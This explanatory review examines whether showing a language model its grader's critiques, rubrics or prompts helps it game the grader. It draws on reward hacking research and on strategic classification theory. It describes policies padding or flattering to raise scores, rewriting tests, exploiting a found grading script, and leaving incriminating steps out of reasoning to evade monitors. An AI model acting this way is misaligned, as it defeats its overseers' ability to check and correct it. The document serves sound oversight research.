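# Does showing an AI model how its overseer reasons help the model game the overseer?

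## What an overseer can reveal, and to whom

Developers of large language models use other models to train and check them. During training, an automated grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. After release, other automated checks look for misuse and misbehaviour. Some graders return only a number, but others also write out their reasons, and the developer must decide whether to let the model being trained read them.

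*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a training run on small grid puzzles, in which a model has to find the shortest path from a start cell to a destination without crossing blocked cells. On one grid, the model answered that no path exists. A larger model, acting as grader, marked this wrong and explained that the first model had given up too early, because it could move down from the second cell of the top row and reach the goal in two more steps down. The grader also recommended checking all four directions from every visited cell. With these comments added to its prompt, the first model gave the right moves on its second attempt.

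Few developers would hesitate to show that comment, because a short program can check the proposed path through the grid, and knowing more about the grader won't make a wrong path right. But Song and colleagues also train on short stories, where the score is a language model's opinion. Suppose that grader marks a story down because the ending lacked emotional weight. After seeing the comment, the model may write a better ending next time, or it may learn that an emotional last paragraph raises the score regardless of the rest of the story. The developer has to decide whether to show the comment before knowing which will happen.

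### Policies, overseers and scores

The model being trained is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, this rule maps each prompt to a probability distribution over outputs. The overseer is whatever scores or checks the policy.

One common overseer is a reward model, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines as a function that takes a problem and a response and returns a number. Developers often train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The usual loss is −log σ(R(better) − R(worse)), where R is the score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the better answer's score rises above the other's. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 7 means nothing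 by itself. Some reward models output only the score, while others first write a critique and derive the score from it.

A judge is a language model that a developer has prompted to grade outputs. It often gives written reasons and sometimes follows a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A monitor looks for misbehaviour in the policy's outputs, actions or written reasoning. People and simple programs can also be overseers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, describes rules that compare a final answer with the known solution or run code against test cases. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs. It did use them for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no such rule exists, but it limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the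 final stage's 1,700 steps.

No overseer measures quality perfectly, so researchers distinguish the proxy score, which the policy trains on, from the gold score, a better measure of true quality that the policy does not train on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found an inexpensive way to get both. They used a large reward model in place of a human to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. The large model could then give a gold score at any point in training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, keep this arrangement and formalize the general case, in which human preferences define a gold reward that nobody observes and only an estimate fitted to a finite number of comparisons is available for training. *Reward Hacking in the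 Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls the difference between true and proxy reward the proxy gap.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without raising true quality. A stricter definition, which Wang and colleagues trace to earlier formal work, requires true quality to fall. The looser definition also includes cases where quality stays the same, such as a story that becomes more pleasing to its grader but no better.

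Gaming means changing what the overseer sees in order to pass, without having the quality the overseer should detect. It does not depend on a reward. A policy can game a deployment monitor that never affects its training, for instance by leaving an incriminating step out of its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues catalogue forms of gaming that include padding, flattery, invented reasoning attached to a correct answer, and agents rewriting the tests meant to check them.

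### How a score changes the policy

Much current training uses a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of answers (16 of them in the case of DeepSeek-R1) and the overseer scores each one. The procedure then subtracts the group's average from every score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

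advantage of answer i = (score of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Say a judge gives four answers 5, 3, 3 and 1. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first answer's wording more likely and the last answer's less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model keep the changes gradual. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) tries to fix this weakness.

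The policy never needs to be shown its score, where the score came from or what earned it. Even if the judge has written a page of reasons, plain GRPO doesn't use them. Song and colleagues call this kind of reward "unreasonably uninformative", since a right-or-wrong verdict carries a single bit per attempt. The argument for using the judge's reasons is that they can supply some of the missing information.

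### What there is to disclose

Disclosure means giving the policy information about its overseer. A developer can give very little or nearly everything. Roughly from least to most, the options are these:

1. That oversight exists. The policy learns that something grades or watches it, and nothing about how.
2. The intended standard, such as "write a story that a careful reader would enjoy". This describes what the developer wants, which may differ from what the overseer rewards.
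3. The criteria and their weights. A rubric might give plot 40 points and style 20.
4. The score of each answer.
5. The written reasons for the score. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a critic model with exactly this job. The critic receives the task, the policy's attempts and the official scoring, and has to turn them into one or two suggestions based strictly on that scoring, with no praise. A policy that reads such advice gets the scoring rules in paraphrase, a piece at a time.
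6. The overseer's prompt or internals. The judge's prompt in *RewardAnything* (2025) tells it to place a stated principle above general preferences, to think briefly and to score from 1 to 5, with a short definition for each grade. For a reward model that has no prompt, the equivalent is its weights, and whoever holds those can score any number of drafts in private.

Revealing the criteria is different in kind from revealing the standard. A policy given only the standard has little to act on except the task itself. Once it is also given the criteria, it can compare the two and find where they differ, which is where gaming is rewarded.

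The rest of the order is less strict. A single score reveals less than a rubric, but ten thousand scores may reveal more, including habits of the judge that aren't in the rubric. A judge's written reasons are also an uncertain guide to how it judges, because they need not mention everything that affected its score. In one design that *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes, the score is the probability that the judge model answers "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. An explanation given alongside that score could be sensible and still leave out what produced it.

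Not every overseer has all six things to disclose. A reward model that outputs only numbers produces no reasons that could be disclosed. A unit test's internals are a few lines of code, so publishing them is almost the same as publishing the criteria.

### Three routes to the policy

The most direct way to give a policy information about its overseer is to put it in the prompt. Song and colleagues' prompt contains the question, the policy's previous attempt and the judge's critique, and asks for a fresh solution. It also forbids any mention of the critique, so that a reader of the new answer cannot tell that the policy had help. The policy can use the information immediately, but loses it when the prompt is removed. Such information can also get into the prompt by accident. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript,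 one of several selected as illustrations, in which a model found a grading script in its working environment and then added an irrelevant piece of text-processing code to its program because the script checked for it.

Text used in training has a longer-lasting effect. Song and colleagues train on a judge's critiques in two ways. In self-distillation, the policy revises its answer after reading the critique, and training then makes the revised answer more likely in reply to the original question alone, so the critique still affects the policy when it is no longer shown. In feedback modelling, the policy learns to predict the critique word for word. This is meant to improve its grasp of the task, and the trained policy can also criticise and revise its own drafts. A policy that predicts a judge's critiques well has also learned a good deal about the judge, including its blind spots. *Critique-GRPO*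 (2025) trains the policy on its first attempts and its critique-guided revisions at the same time.

Training text can also be about the overseer. Højmark and colleagues train models on invented documents that describe what graders reward, and they give two reasons for not stating this in the prompt instead. A model might disbelieve an odd claim in a prompt, and a capable model might take the claim for a test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants. The same statement can therefore have different effects in training text and in a prompt. A rubric that a company publishes for auditors or customers may also end up in the training text for its next model.

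The reward is the remaining route by which information about the overseer reaches the policy. It contains no words, but every GRPO update moves the policy towards what the overseer scored highly. A developer can hide comments and rubrics from the policy, but cannot withhold the reward and still train on it. An overseer can therefore stay completely secret only if its verdicts never reach the policy in any form, as with a monitor that only keeps a log. If the monitor blocks an action and the policy can see that the action failed, the failure reveals something about what the monitor disallows.

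### Two questions that are easy to run together

Testing whether disclosure increases gaming of a given overseer requires keeping the overseer fixed, changing only what the policy knows about it, and comparing proxy with gold scores. The gold scores are essential because a rise in a judge's marks after the policy has read its comments could mean that the policy has improved, that it has learned to please the judge, or both.

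Whether disclosure harms a given overseer is a separate question from whether an overseer built for disclosure does better than a secret one, because somebody who expects the policy to know the rules will write different rules. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10 of every 100 bad answers while its rubric is secret, and 30 once the policy knows it. A plainer judge, designed to be disclosed, wrongly passes 15 whether or not the policy knows its rubric. Disclosure harms the first judge, but whether a developer should prefer that judge depends on how likely its rubric is to leak. If the rubric leaks with probability p, the expected number of wrong passes is 10 + 20p, which exceeds 15 when p is above one in four. This calculation leaves out a benefit of openness, since a policy that has read good criteria may produce fewer bad answers to begin with.

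### Two ways gaming arises

A policy can game its overseer by forming a view of what the overseer rewards and acting on it. Højmark and colleagues call this disposition reward-seeking, whether the overseer is a reward model, a test or a monitor. A policy can also game its overseer without such reasoning. In a well-known case that they contrast with reward-seeking, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points without finishing the race. The agent had no concept of an overseer, and training reinforced the circling because it scored well.

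*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what reinforcement learning selects for, argues that whatever internal patterns produce rewarded behaviour gain influence over the model. These can include a tendency to work out what will be rewarded, or a collection of narrow habits such as hardcoding test cases and flattering the user (examples from a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*). Both can earn full reward in training, where their outputs may look the same.

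A policy that reasons about its grader can use a disclosed rubric on the next answer, with no further training. Without a rubric, it will guess the grading criteria, and it may guess well. For a policy made of habits, the rubric is only more text in the prompt, and the reward still shapes its behavior when the rubric is hidden. Disclosure can still affect such a policy by changing what it tries. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the policy produces, and the essay notes that many current models probably finish training without certain reward hacks because they never came across them. A comment that happens to point at a loophole could lead the policy to try it for the first time.

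It is uncertain which of the two a training run will produce. The essay argues that varied training should favour a policy that works out what earns reward, because such a policy still does well in unfamiliar environments, where narrow habits fail. But it also acknowledges that developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one habit for each would be enough, and that habits are quicker to execute than deliberation. A comment on *Physics of RL*, a forum post that formalises some of these dynamics, suggests that a model that thinks explicitly about reward might be more likely to stumble on strategies that earn it, even if it is bad at this at first, and might carry what it learns from one environment to the next. If so, a policy could begin training with a set of habits and end with a working model of its grader, even if nobody had shown it a rubric.

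## Publishing or hiding a fixed rule: strategic classification

Lenders and universities had to choose whether to publish their criteria long before anyone trained a language model against a judge. Computer scientists study this choice under the name strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two groups, such as loan applications to approve and to deny. The classification is strategic when people can change the information the classifier uses so that it puts them in the better group.

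*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child will do at school. If a school announced that it counted books, parents could fill an attic with cheap, unread books, and the count would lose its value as a predictor. A school that kept this secret could go on using the count until parents found out.

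### A designer, an agent and a cost

Hardt and colleagues describe a game with two players. The designer moves first and commits to a classifier f, which gives every possible set of features a value of +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An agent with true features x then looks at f and decides which features u to present. Changing x into u costs c(x, u), and the agent chooses the u that maximises

f(u) − c(x, u)

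This choice is the agent's best response. Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so an agent changes its features only if it can reach an accepted u for less than 2. An agent that already passes, or that cannot afford to pass, changes nothing. The designer wants the verdict on the presented features to match the agent's true label as often as possible. That label depends on x alone, since an attic full of books does not make a child better prepared. (Changes that do improve the agent, such as studying, need a different model.)

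A small example shows when hiding the classifier helps. Suppose that agents' quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that agents at 0.5 or above are qualified. The designer sees a score, which equals quality unless the agent inflates it. Inflation costs 10 per unit, so no agent will inflate by more than 0.2. The table gives the share of all agents that the designer misjudges.

| Threshold | What agents know | Unqualified but accepted | Qualified but rejected |
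|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | published | 20% | 0% |
| 0.7 | published | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | hidden, believed to be 0.6 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.7 | hidden, believed to be 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5 | hidden, no idea where it is | 0% | 0% |

A published threshold of 0.5 lets in everyone from 0.3 upwards, because they can inflate their scores to reach it. A published threshold of 0.7 makes no errors, because only agents at 0.5 or above can reach it. However, qualified agents between 0.5 and 0.7 now have to inflate their scores to be accepted.

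Suppose the designer hides the threshold of 0.7 and agents believe it is 0.6. Agents between 0.4 and 0.6 inflate to 0.6 and fail. Those between 0.6 and 0.7 think they already pass, so they change nothing and also fail. The designer therefore rejects every qualified agent below 0.7. If agents instead believe the threshold is 0.8, those between 0.6 and 0.8 inflate to 0.8 and pass, but those between 0.5 and 0.6 think they can't reach it and don't try.

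In the last row, hiding the threshold prevents inflation only because inflating costs agents more than they expect to gain. Suppose they think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Inflating by 0.1 then raises an agent's chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 to the agent, but costs 1. No agent inflates, so a threshold of 0.5 sorts everyone correctly. If inflation cost 1 per unit instead of 10, the same step would cost only 0.1, and agents would inflate without knowing where the threshold was, because they would still know that higher scores are better.

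Hiding the threshold therefore helps when it is 0.5. That threshold gives correct verdicts if agents don't inflate their scores, and hiding it keeps them from doing so. Hiding a threshold of 0.7 hurts, because it gives correct verdicts when agents inflate by the right amount, which they can't do without knowing the threshold.

Disclosing the 0.5 threshold causes gaming and errors, so a designer who plans to publish will choose 0.7 instead. The published 0.7 is as accurate as the hidden 0.5, but some qualified agents must inflate to be accepted. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), which mainly studies partial disclosure, measures this as social burden, the average amount that a qualified agent must spend to be sure of acceptance. With a published 0.7, two in five qualified agents inflate, by 0.1 on average, which makes the burden 0.4. With a hidden 0.5 that nobody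 tries to game, qualified agents spend nothing.

### When a published rule can be as good as a secret one

Hikri and Rosenfeld cite a known result that generalises the perfect published threshold. In their standard setting, the best classifier for agents who know the rule and game it is as accurate as the best classifier for agents who never game. The classifiers in this setting are linear, which means they add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Every agent can move the same distance in any direction, so the designer can shift the boundary by that distance, as in the move from 0.5 to 0.7.

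The result depends on how much effort agents need to change each feature. Hardt and colleagues show that when each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit of increase, the designer loses nothing by weighting features in proportion to those amounts. A feature that agents can change without effort then gets no weight, however well it predicts quality when nobody is gaming. If all the informative features are easy to fake, the best published rule will be poor, and a secret rule that agents cannot guess could do much better. They expect their analysis to show that secrecy is necessary for good performance in some cases.

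Their experiment used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They set a penalty by hand for changing each of 15 features. The penalty was high for removing a web address, because the spammer loses the visits it would have brought, and low for adding words. They then simulated spammers who responded to each classifier, using a different cost function (the formula for these penalties) from the one their algorithm had assumed. The algorithm beat a standard linear classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. But the simulated spammers knew both classifiers, so the experiment is evidence about how to write a rule for publication and doesn't test whether hiding a rule helps.

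A published rule also does worse when qualified agents don't game it. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, object that the best published spam filter may reach its accuracy only if legitimate senders also rewrite their emails to get past it. In their model, only the unqualified change their features. Under this assumption, the threshold example no longer has a perfect published rule, and the total error is at least 20% at any published threshold. A threshold of 0.5 still wrongly accepts 20%. A threshold of 0.7 now wrongly rejects 20%, because the qualified agents below it no longer inflate their features. A threshold of 0.6 wrongly accepts 10% and wrongly rejects 10%. A hidden threshold of 0.5 that nobody can guess still makes no errors.

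Unequal abilities have a similar effect. If half the agents can inflate by 0.2 and the other half cannot at all, the best published threshold misjudges 10% of all agents. So the case for publication is strongest when gaming is hard, and about equally hard for everyone, qualified or not.

### Rules that leak, and rules that agents learn

Hardt and colleagues write that secrecy "is not a robust solution to the problem" of gaming, because information about a classifier may leak, and outsiders can often infer how it works from its decisions. In Germany, for example, the credit-scoring company SCHUFA keeps its algorithm secret, and campaigners collected data from the public to try to reconstruct it.

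The risk of a leak is a reason to publish a rule only if some rule works well when published. If a hidden threshold of 0.5 might leak, publishing a threshold of 0.7 that makes no errors is safer. But if only unqualified people inflate their scores, the best published rule misjudges 20% of cases. The secret rule cannot do worse than that, even if it is certain to leak.

Even without a full leak, agents will often know part of a hidden rule. Early work left this case out. *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) divides the designer's loss under a transparent rule by its loss under a hidden one. It assumes that people report truthfully when the rule is hidden, so hiding the rule can never leave the designer worse off.

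*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that agents know the classifier. In its model, each agent sees the features of m other agents and the decisions they received, uses these to estimate the classifier, and makes its best response to that estimate. The designer knows none of this and has trained a classifier that is robust to agents who know it exactly. The paper calls such a designer an "optimistic firm" because it hopes that a rule built for publication will work just as well in secret.

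Their "price of opacity" is a rule's error when agents respond to their estimate of the rule, minus its error when they respond to the rule itself. In the threshold example, if the threshold is 0.7 and hidden, the price of opacity is 20 percentage points when agents believe it is 0.6 and 10 points when they believe it is 0.8. If the threshold is 0.5 and agents have no idea where it is, the price of opacity is −20 points, meaning that hiding the threshold reduces error.

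A small error in estimating the rule can change the verdict on many agents. Suppose agents estimate the hidden 0.7 as 0.69. The two thresholds give different verdicts on only about 1% of the population. But every agent from 0.5 up to 0.69 inflates to exactly 0.69 and fails. Agents from 0.69 up to 0.7 also fail, because they think they already pass and don't inflate. In total, the error changes the verdict on 20% of the population. Ghalme and colleagues call the agents whose verdict changes the "enlargement set", because it enlarges the small region in which the rule and the estimate give different verdicts. An estimate of 0.71 would have changed the verdict on only 1%, the agents between 0.5 and 0.51 who no longer think they can pass.

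The size of the enlargement set gives a test for whether hiding a rule increases its error. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. An agent that knows the rule passes whenever it can afford to. Ignorance can therefore turn an acceptance into a rejection, but never a rejection into an acceptance.
2. Everyone in the enlargement set is thus someone whom the published rule accepts and the hidden rule rejects. If the agent is qualified, hiding the rule adds an error. If the agent is unqualified, hiding removes one.
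3. The price of opacity is therefore the share of agents who are qualified and in the set, minus the share who are unqualified and in the set.
4. Each of those unqualified agents is an error of the published rule, so their share cannot exceed the published rule's error.
5. Write E for the size of the whole set, U for its unqualified part and e for the published rule's error. The price is (E − U) − U = E − 2U, which is at least E − 2e.

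The price of opacity is therefore positive whenever the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the published rule's error. A published threshold of 0.7 has zero error, so hiding it does harm if doing so changes any verdict. A published threshold of 0.5 has an error of 20%, and the enlargement set is also 20%, so the condition fails. The price is negative in that case because everyone who loses a place was unqualified.

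Ghalme and colleagues find negative prices of opacity in simulation too. When they drew a population from two overlapping bell curves, centred at 0 and 1, the price stayed well below zero no matter how many decisions the agents saw. They also note that a hidden rule can sometimes serve the designer better than the best possible published rule.

### How large the price is

Their main synthetic experiment closely resembles the threshold example. Quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, agents above 0 are qualified, and an agent can inflate by up to 2. The designer learns from 4,000 labelled examples, and each agent sees between 4 and 4,096 decisions. When agents saw very few decisions, the price of opacity was about 0.5, or 50 percentage points. About 48% of this population are qualified but have to inflate to pass a threshold of 2, so nearly all of these agents must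 have failed.

The price fell as the agents saw more decisions, but it levelled off at about 0.3 after around 100, even though the error in their estimates had become negligible at around 30. The threshold example suggests why a price remained. A slightly low estimate makes everyone who inflates miss the threshold, while a slightly high one does almost no harm. A related experiment in one dimension fits this explanation, since the price was about 0.35 in roughly half the runs and zero in the rest.

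For a more realistic test, Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. The classifier saw six features that borrowers can influence, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. An ordinary linear classifier reached 84% accuracy when nobody gamed it, and the robust classifier came close to that when borrowers knew exactly how it worked and gamed it. Hiding the robust classifier lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when borrowers had seen few decisions, and by about 4 points even when they had seen 4,096. With the larger samples of decisions, most borrowers changed the right features, but many stopped just short of the decision boundary.

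The errors fell on creditworthy borrowers. When they had few decisions to learn from, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of those the published rule would have approved. The paper used Prosper's social network to trace what borrowers would have learned from their contacts. One borrower would have received a loan on her true features, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was refused.

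The borrowers' responses were simulated, and the "true" labels were Prosper's own credit grades, not repayment records. The results also depend on agents aiming exactly at their estimated boundary. The gap shrank when agents could spend a little extra to be safe, but closing it took about 1,000 observed decisions and a safety margin of 10% of the agent's maximum spending.

Ghalme and colleagues take their findings as a reason for firms to be transparent, which is convincing for a firm that already uses a rule designed to be published. But the price of opacity only compares hiding that rule with publishing it. It leaves out the best rule for a firm that intends to keep its rule secret. The paper leaves finding that rule as an open problem but solves a special case. A designer who can predict what agents will believe can train the classifier against that belief, with guarantees like those for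 a published rule. The harm in the experiments therefore comes from the designer's ignorance of how agents will respond. A designer who knew that applicants believed the threshold was 0.6 could use 0.6, and would misjudge 10% of them instead of 20%.

### When the designer is still learning

In practice, a designer often starts with a poor rule and corrects it after mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, compare how many mistakes such a designer makes with and without revealing its current classifier.

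They replace costs with a manipulation graph. Each node is a possible set of features, and an arrow from one node to another means that an agent can change the first set into the second. Two numbers measure how much gaming the graph allows. The largest number of arrows leaving any node, k_out, limits how many other feature sets an agent can present. The largest number arriving at any node, k_in, limits how many other feature sets can be changed into the same one. Agents arrive one at a time, and after each decision the designer learns the agent's true label but sees only the features the agent chose to present.

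*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the designer reveals the classifier, the number of mistakes is at most d × k_out, up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when nobody games the classifier. The paper also shows that no deterministic learner can do substantially better in the worst case.

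Shao and colleagues then hide the current classifier and let agents see only the earlier ones. Each agent responds to a weighted average, in which the latest classifier has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. With γ between 0 and 1, a higher value means a longer memory. The designer can now guarantee only about

d × k_out × k_in / (1 − γ)

mistakes, again leaving out logarithmic factors. With d = 3, five arrows in and out, and γ = 0.9, the guarantee worsens from around 15 mistakes to around 750. There is a ceiling, because a cautious designer can always keep its mistakes to roughly the number of candidate rules. The authors also prove that each of the two extra factors is unavoidable in some cases, but not that both must apply at once.

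The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from the agents' memory. After the designer corrects its rule, agents keep responding to its earlier rules, and the designer keeps misjudging them until that memory fades. In the threshold example, if a lender used 0.5 last year and secretly moves to 0.7, applicants will still aim for 0.5, and the lender will turn away every qualified applicant below 0.7.

The factor k_in comes from lost information. An agent that knows it cannot pass has no reason to change its features, so when the designer wrongly rejects it, the designer sees its true features and can learn from them. An agent that doesn't know the rule may move to another node in the hope of passing. The designer then learns that it rejected a qualified agent, but not which of up to k_in kinds of agent it was. The same factor appears under a published rule if agents with no chance of passing move anyway.

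These bounds describe the worst case, with an adversary choosing the agents and the designer using a deterministic algorithm. They also assume that one of the candidate rules makes no mistakes when agents know it and respond to it. The published 0.7 is such a rule, so a secret rule cannot do better. The hidden classifier becomes public one round late, so the results apply better to admission cut-offs that universities publish every year than to a rule that outsiders never see.

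Agents that experiment can make things even worse. Shao and colleagues study agents that use common learning algorithms, which mostly choose the option with the best record but sometimes try another. They construct a case with only two candidate rules in which the designer's mistakes grow without limit, because some agents keep choosing the wrong disguise even after the designer has found the right rule.

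### From applicants to policies

Ghalme, Shao and their colleagues had people in mind. Applying their results to a language model in training is an inference that depends on what corresponds to the agent's cost, aims and knowledge.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a candidate for the cost. It treats the provider of the reward model as the designer and the language model as the agent. The cost is the KL penalty, which is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities are from those of a base model. The policy maximises its expected reward minus this penalty. The optimal policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

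In their example, the base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these answers at 1 and 2. If the provider uses those values as rewards, with β = 1, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%. If the provider anticipates the pull of the base model and sets the rewards at 0 and 3, the share rises to 69%. Like the designer who publishes 0.7 when the true standard is 0.5, the provider does better by exaggerating its real preferences, though it does so to overcome the base model's pull rather than to offset inflation.

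Unlike the cost of faking an application, the KL penalty depends on how unusual an answer is, not on whether it is honest. A policy that always gives a particular answer incurs a penalty of β × ln(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of giving that answer. The penalty is 2.3β for an answer that the base model gives one time in ten, and 13.8β for one that it gives one time in a million. A base model probably produces padding and flattery easily, so the penalty for them would be small, while the penalty for a correct proof that it rarely finds would be large. If so, the analysis by Hardt and colleagues suggests that an overseer designed to be disclosed should give little weight to style, however well style tracks quality before training. A developer may also set β very low or omit the penalty, which leaves little to discourage gaming.

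Costs matter even more when the overseer gives a graded score. An applicant who has passed has no reason to inflate further, but a policy can gain from every extra point. Dong and colleagues also model agents that maximise a score minus a cost, and show that under some cost functions no best response exists. If each padded sentence adds one point and costs half a point, the policy always gains by adding another.

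The agent's aims are harder to map onto AI training. An applicant wants the loan both before and after seeing the lender's rule. A policy may start training with no view about its overseer, and training shapes whatever aims it develops. For a policy made of habits, f(u) − c(x, u) describes where training tends to take it, but the policy itself need not be pursuing anything. A reward-seeking policy is more like the applicant because it acts on a belief about the rule, and a false belief could mislead it just as 0.6 misleads the applicants in the example. But training can weaken or strengthen the policy's tendency to seek reward, whereas a lender can't change how much its applicants want the loan.

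A policy differs from a borrower most in how much it knows about the rule. The borrowers in the Prosper experiment saw at most 4,096 decisions each, while a training run that scores 16 answers to each of 10,000 questions gives the policy 160,000 scores for its own answers. The policy also doesn't need to estimate the boundary and stop there, because answers that fall just short score badly and the next update favours those that went further. This makes it more like the agents who added a safety margin. Over a long run, a hidden overseer used for training would therefore probably end up acting much like a published one, and the price of opacity would shrink towards zero. That would remove both the harm of hiding a rule like 0.7 and the benefit of hiding one like 0.5.

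Lending also differs from overseeing a model because a lender needs the application only to make its decision, so inflation by a creditworthy borrower doesn't harm the lender. A policy's answer, however, is what the user receives. An overseer that expects padding and raises its standard to compensate may rank answers perfectly and still train the policy to pad its good ones. In the threshold example, the published threshold of 0.7 counts as error-free because all the qualified agents pass. But the work they submit could be worse than it would be under a hidden threshold of 0.5 that doesn't lead agents to inflate.

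A developer, however, can know more than the optimistic firm. It can sample the policy's answers as often as it likes and train another policy to search for the overseer's mistakes. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) sets up a similar game, in which one policy looks for outputs on which several preference models disagree and the other tries to avoid them. Disagreement serves as a sign of error because human preferences are not available during training. In tests with a synthetic judge standing in for the human, the trained policies produced more comparisons in which the preference models disagreed strongly and the judge's preference was reversed. A developer with such tools can partly predict how a policy will respond to a hidden overseer, which the designer in the loan experiment could not do.

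The nearest equivalent to the hidden 0.5 is a monitor that only keeps a log, so the policy has no decisions to learn from. Even then, hiding the rule works only if the policy can't guess what the monitor looks for, or would have to give something up to act on a guess. If it can leave a suspicious phrase out of its written reasoning without giving anything up, it may do so even without evidence that the monitor checks for that phrase.

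## What an explanation gives away, and whether it leads to improvement or gaming

A lender that keeps its rule secret may still have to tell a rejected applicant why they were turned down, and the explanation reveals part of the rule. A judge's comment on a policy's answer likewise reveals part of how the judge evaluates answers, and how much it reveals depends on the comment's form. The comment does harm if the easiest way to act on it is to game the judge rather than improve the answer.

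### How much one explanation reveals

Suppose a judge scores stories by adding up d weighted features:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

To learn this rule, an outsider who sees only scores must find d + 1 numbers, the d weights and the constant b. Each score gives one equation, so the outsider needs d + 1 queries, and that many are enough if the outsider chooses the stories well. For example, if the rule is 1 + 4 × plot + 2 × style + 3 × length, four scores are enough to find all of it. A story with zero for every feature scores 1, which is the constant, and stories with a single feature raised to 1 score 5, 3 and 4, each of which is the constant plus that feature's weight.

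Now suppose the judge returns the gradient with each score, meaning how much the score would change per unit of each feature. For this rule, the gradient is (4, 2, 3) for every story. A story with 1 for plot, 1 for style and 0 for length scores 7, and subtracting 4 for plot and 2 for style leaves the constant, 1. One score and its gradient are therefore enough to recover the rule, however many features it has.

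Another common form is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a nearby case that the rule would have accepted. If the rule is linear and the explanation always describes the nearest such case, one explanation reveals the boundary, because the shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle. If the rule uses only one feature, telling one applicant that 0.7 would have been enough reveals the threshold.

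*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extends the argument to a neural network with one hidden layer of h units. Such a network is made of linear pieces, each with a constant gradient. The paper's algorithm searches along a random line for places where the gradient changes. At each one, the difference between the gradients on either side equals one unit's weights, except possibly for the sign. After finding all h units, the algorithm recovers the signs by solving a set of linear equations. The number of gradient queries grows roughly as h log h and does not depend on d, the number of input features, whereas reconstructing the network from outputs alone takes at least on the order of d × h queries. The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a combination of the others'.

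They also trained copies of image classifiers from queries. A copy of a small network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy with 10 queries when gradients were included, and with 1,000 when they weren't. For the same kind of network on small colour photographs, gradients cut the number of queries needed from 10,000 to 100. For two larger networks, the reduction was only about tenfold. Blurring the gradients by averaging them over nearby inputs made practically no difference.

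In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) point out that the effect of an explanation should be measured against the same attacker with the same number of queries but no explanation. Many studies change the attack method as well as adding explanations. In one that mostly avoids this problem, adding explanations to predictions improved the accuracy of the attacker's copy of the model by 1 to 2 percentage points on two easy image tasks and by 7 to 9 points on two harder ones. Other attacks in the review recover decision trees exactly from counterfactual explanations. But pixel-by-pixel explanations of images were useless for one attack that works well on tables of data. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe, and that the risk depends on how faithfully an explanation preserves the information the attacker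 needs, and at what level of detail.

### What carries over to written reasons

A written reason is much less precise than a gradient. The comment "the style is weak" reveals that better style would raise the score, but not that style has a weight of 2 or that length has a weight of 3. Comments on all three features would give the direction of each effect but not its size, so a policy would still need scores to determine which feature to raise first.

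A gradient also comes from the same calculation as the score, whereas a written reason may leave out something that affected the score. If a judge rewards length but its comments mention only plot and style, a policy that learns from the comments alone won't learn that length is rewarded. The reconstruction results therefore don't show that a few comments would let a policy copy its judge.

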